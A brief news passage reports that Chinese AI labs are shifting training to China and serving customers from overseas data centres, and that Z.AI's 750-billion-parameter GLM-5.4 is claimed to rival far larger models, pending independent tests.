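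Chinese laboratories are already adapting. SemiAnalysis expects them to move training to China and use overseas data centres to serve customers, according to AIAIAI.FYI. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion parameters. If independent tests confirm this, Z.AI has offset part of its shortage of chips, and the late arrival of GLM-5.5 will matter less than it seemed to.
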